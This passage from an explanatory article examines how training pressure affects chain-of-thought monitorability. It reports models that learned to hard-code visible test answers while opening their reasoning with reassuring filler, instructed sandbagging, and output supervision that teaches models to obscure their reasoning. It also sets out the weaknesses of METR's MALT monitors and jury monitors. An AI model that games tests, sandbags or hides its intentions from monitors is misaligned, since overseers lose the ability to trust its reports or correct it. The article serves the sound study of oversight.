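They ran this training six times, three with each of two versions of the penalty. By the end of all six runs, the typical trace scored zero, meaning no sign of an early decision. In three runs, 9% to 16% of the final programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. In the other three, 88% to 94% did, not much better than the 98% in a run without a monitor. A developer couldn't tell from the score alone which kind of run they had.

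In the runs with heavy cheating, the models had learned to begin with filler. All 128 sampled traces from one run opened with a promise to read the tests carefully, and 119 of its 120 cheating programs then hard-coded the visible answer. The format rules may have contributed, since they required at least 40 words of reasoning, which left room for filler.

The penalty didn't depend on admissions of cheating, yet the traces still came to resemble careful work. The experiment is therefore relevant to tutorials that reward words such as "First" and "Next". A language reward differs because cheating in this task was associated with deciding early, but has no obvious connection with using a foreign word. Still, a high language score is as uninformative about cheating as Zhou and Tao's score of zero.

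### Harmlessness scores and style judges

DeepSeek's harmlessness model was much closer to OpenAI's penalty than DeepSeek's language reward was, because it scored the content of the reasoning. Suppose someone asks the model being trained how to poison a neighbour's dog. It refuses in every sample, but in half of them its reasoning lists some poisons first. The answers are identical, so if the harmlessness model marks down the lists, training will make them less common. The trained model may stop considering how to help with such requests, which would be an improvement, or it may keep considering it without writing it down.

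A harmlessness model scores text for risks, biases and offensive or dangerous material, and might not penalize a plan to edit a unit test. The training pressure against admitting reward hacking could therefore be weaker than in OpenAI's experiment. The pressure against revealing more dangerous intentions could be just as strong, and those are more important for a monitor to detect. A guide that recommends this set-up should include either OpenAI's warning or advice to score only the answer, as DeepSeek did with its helpfulness model.

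A style judge's risk falls somewhere between that of a language reward and that of a harmlessness score. Unsloth's sample instruction mentions only a robotic tone, but unlike with a word counter, an admission of cheating could still affect the score from a judge that reads the whole text.

The accidental grading at OpenAI seems to have done little measurable harm, which is somewhat reassuring about judges of this kind. But OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the chain of thought would reduce monitorability, and it has kept its policy of trying not to grade the reasoning. Its graders also affected only a small part of training, whereas a reader who adds a style judge to a tutorial's code would normally apply it to every output.

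### Pressure from the final answer

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes direct pressure on it, but a reward on the answer can still change the chain of thought because the same weights produce both. Schulz, drawing on work by Marks and colleagues, also describes a second route, through the answer's dependence on the reasoning before it. Suppose the model admits to cheating in half the answers that follow reasoning with a stated plan to cheat, and in none of the answers that follow reasoning without one. Penalizing admissions in the answer then lowers the average reward for reasoning that states the plan, even though the grader never sees that reasoning.

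Schulz reports that penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output can also suppress discussion of cheating in its chain of thought while the model continues to cheat. Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) extended this in *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*, which reports that a model trained only on its outputs can learn to obscure its reasoning and then do the same on tasks outside that training.

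This makes a simple rule against rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought look less adequate. A developer could follow the rule, train the final answers to sound innocent, and end up with less informative reasoning than a developer who rewarded English in the trace. Schulz mentions a partial remedy of having different models write the reasoning and the answer. This prevents training on the answer from changing the reasoning through shared weights, but it makes training more expensive and is well beyond what most tutorials attempt.

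This risk is smaller in the training that most RLVR guides describe, because rewarding a correct answer such as 43 puts no obvious pressure on a model to sound innocent. A judge that scores the answer's tone or safety might create that pressure.

### What people and monitors can follow

If monitors struggled with mixed languages, a language reward could help oversight enough to outweigh some risk. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR tested monitors only on the 2,690 records that people had checked.

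The collection includes 103 cases in which models reward hacked or ignored a task's constraints without being prompted to. METR mostly had to instruct models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly. METR then removed references to those instructions from the reasoning so that the monitor couldn't simply look for them.

Each monitor was a language model that gave every record a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. An AUROC of 0.96 means the monitor gives a randomly chosen hacking record a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 96% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

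A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When METR allowed the monitors to flag 5% of harmless records, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved reward hacking, a monitor with these rates would flag 87 of them and 495 harmless runs, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

To test the effect of readability, METR had a language model rewrite the agents' reasoning in four ways. One version was at most half as long, one was vague and terse, one switched between languages such as English, Japanese and Russian, and one added irrelevant digressions. The monitors did about as well with these versions as with the originals, even though most people would find the mixed-language version very hard to follow.

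For reward hacking, this result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitors hardly needed the reasoning. Hiding it completely also made little difference, since the hacks were usually visible in the agents' code, and METR had only a few hacking records with visible reasoning. The sandbagging results are more informative, because hiding the reasoning made those monitors noticeably worse, while rewriting it did not.

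The rewriting also left most of the content in place. METR gave its rewriting model an example in which a plan to mislead the user becomes clipped, confusing notes that still include "definitely should sabotage real thing." Such traces are easy to monitor even though they are hard to read. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, training removed the admission itself. METR cautions that its prompted examples are often obvious and that models could become much better at hiding their intentions.

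MALT therefore weakens the argument that developers need a language reward for the sake of automated monitoring. It doesn't affect the argument for users.

Conversely, an expert can sometimes judge a trace that a monitor can't. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models to look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, with access to the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury was right about 42% of the analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

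The jury was much too lenient, labelling only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses from three reasoning models as incorrect. For example, it accepted one model's conclusion that end-of-text markers hidden inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. A human expert rejected this because every function involved stops at the same marker, so the copies fit. Two people who judged the DeepSeek analyses agreed moderately well, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15.

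This test concerned mistakes, which can be harder to spot than an open statement of intent. It shows that a monitor with a readable trace and all the relevant information can still fail because it doesn't understand the subject well enough, a problem that a language reward can't help with.

Roytburg and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked small models to judge whether a trace's answer was correct. In mathematics, the small models' judgments were more often right for traces with higher transfer utility (a correlation of about 0.9). On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared or reversed when the researchers controlled for length or used naturally occurring errors. The researchers suggest that the small models lacked the facts needed to check the science, even when the trace explained it clearly.

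Roytburg and colleagues' rankings also provide little evidence that language rewards make reasoning easier for a weak model to use. DeepSeek's R1 came third of 12 for transfer utility, while Magistral Small, from a family whose developer also used a language reward, came last. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the reward. Magistral Small's traces were among the shortest and least repetitive, which might make them more pleasant for a person to read, but the researchers did not test human readers.
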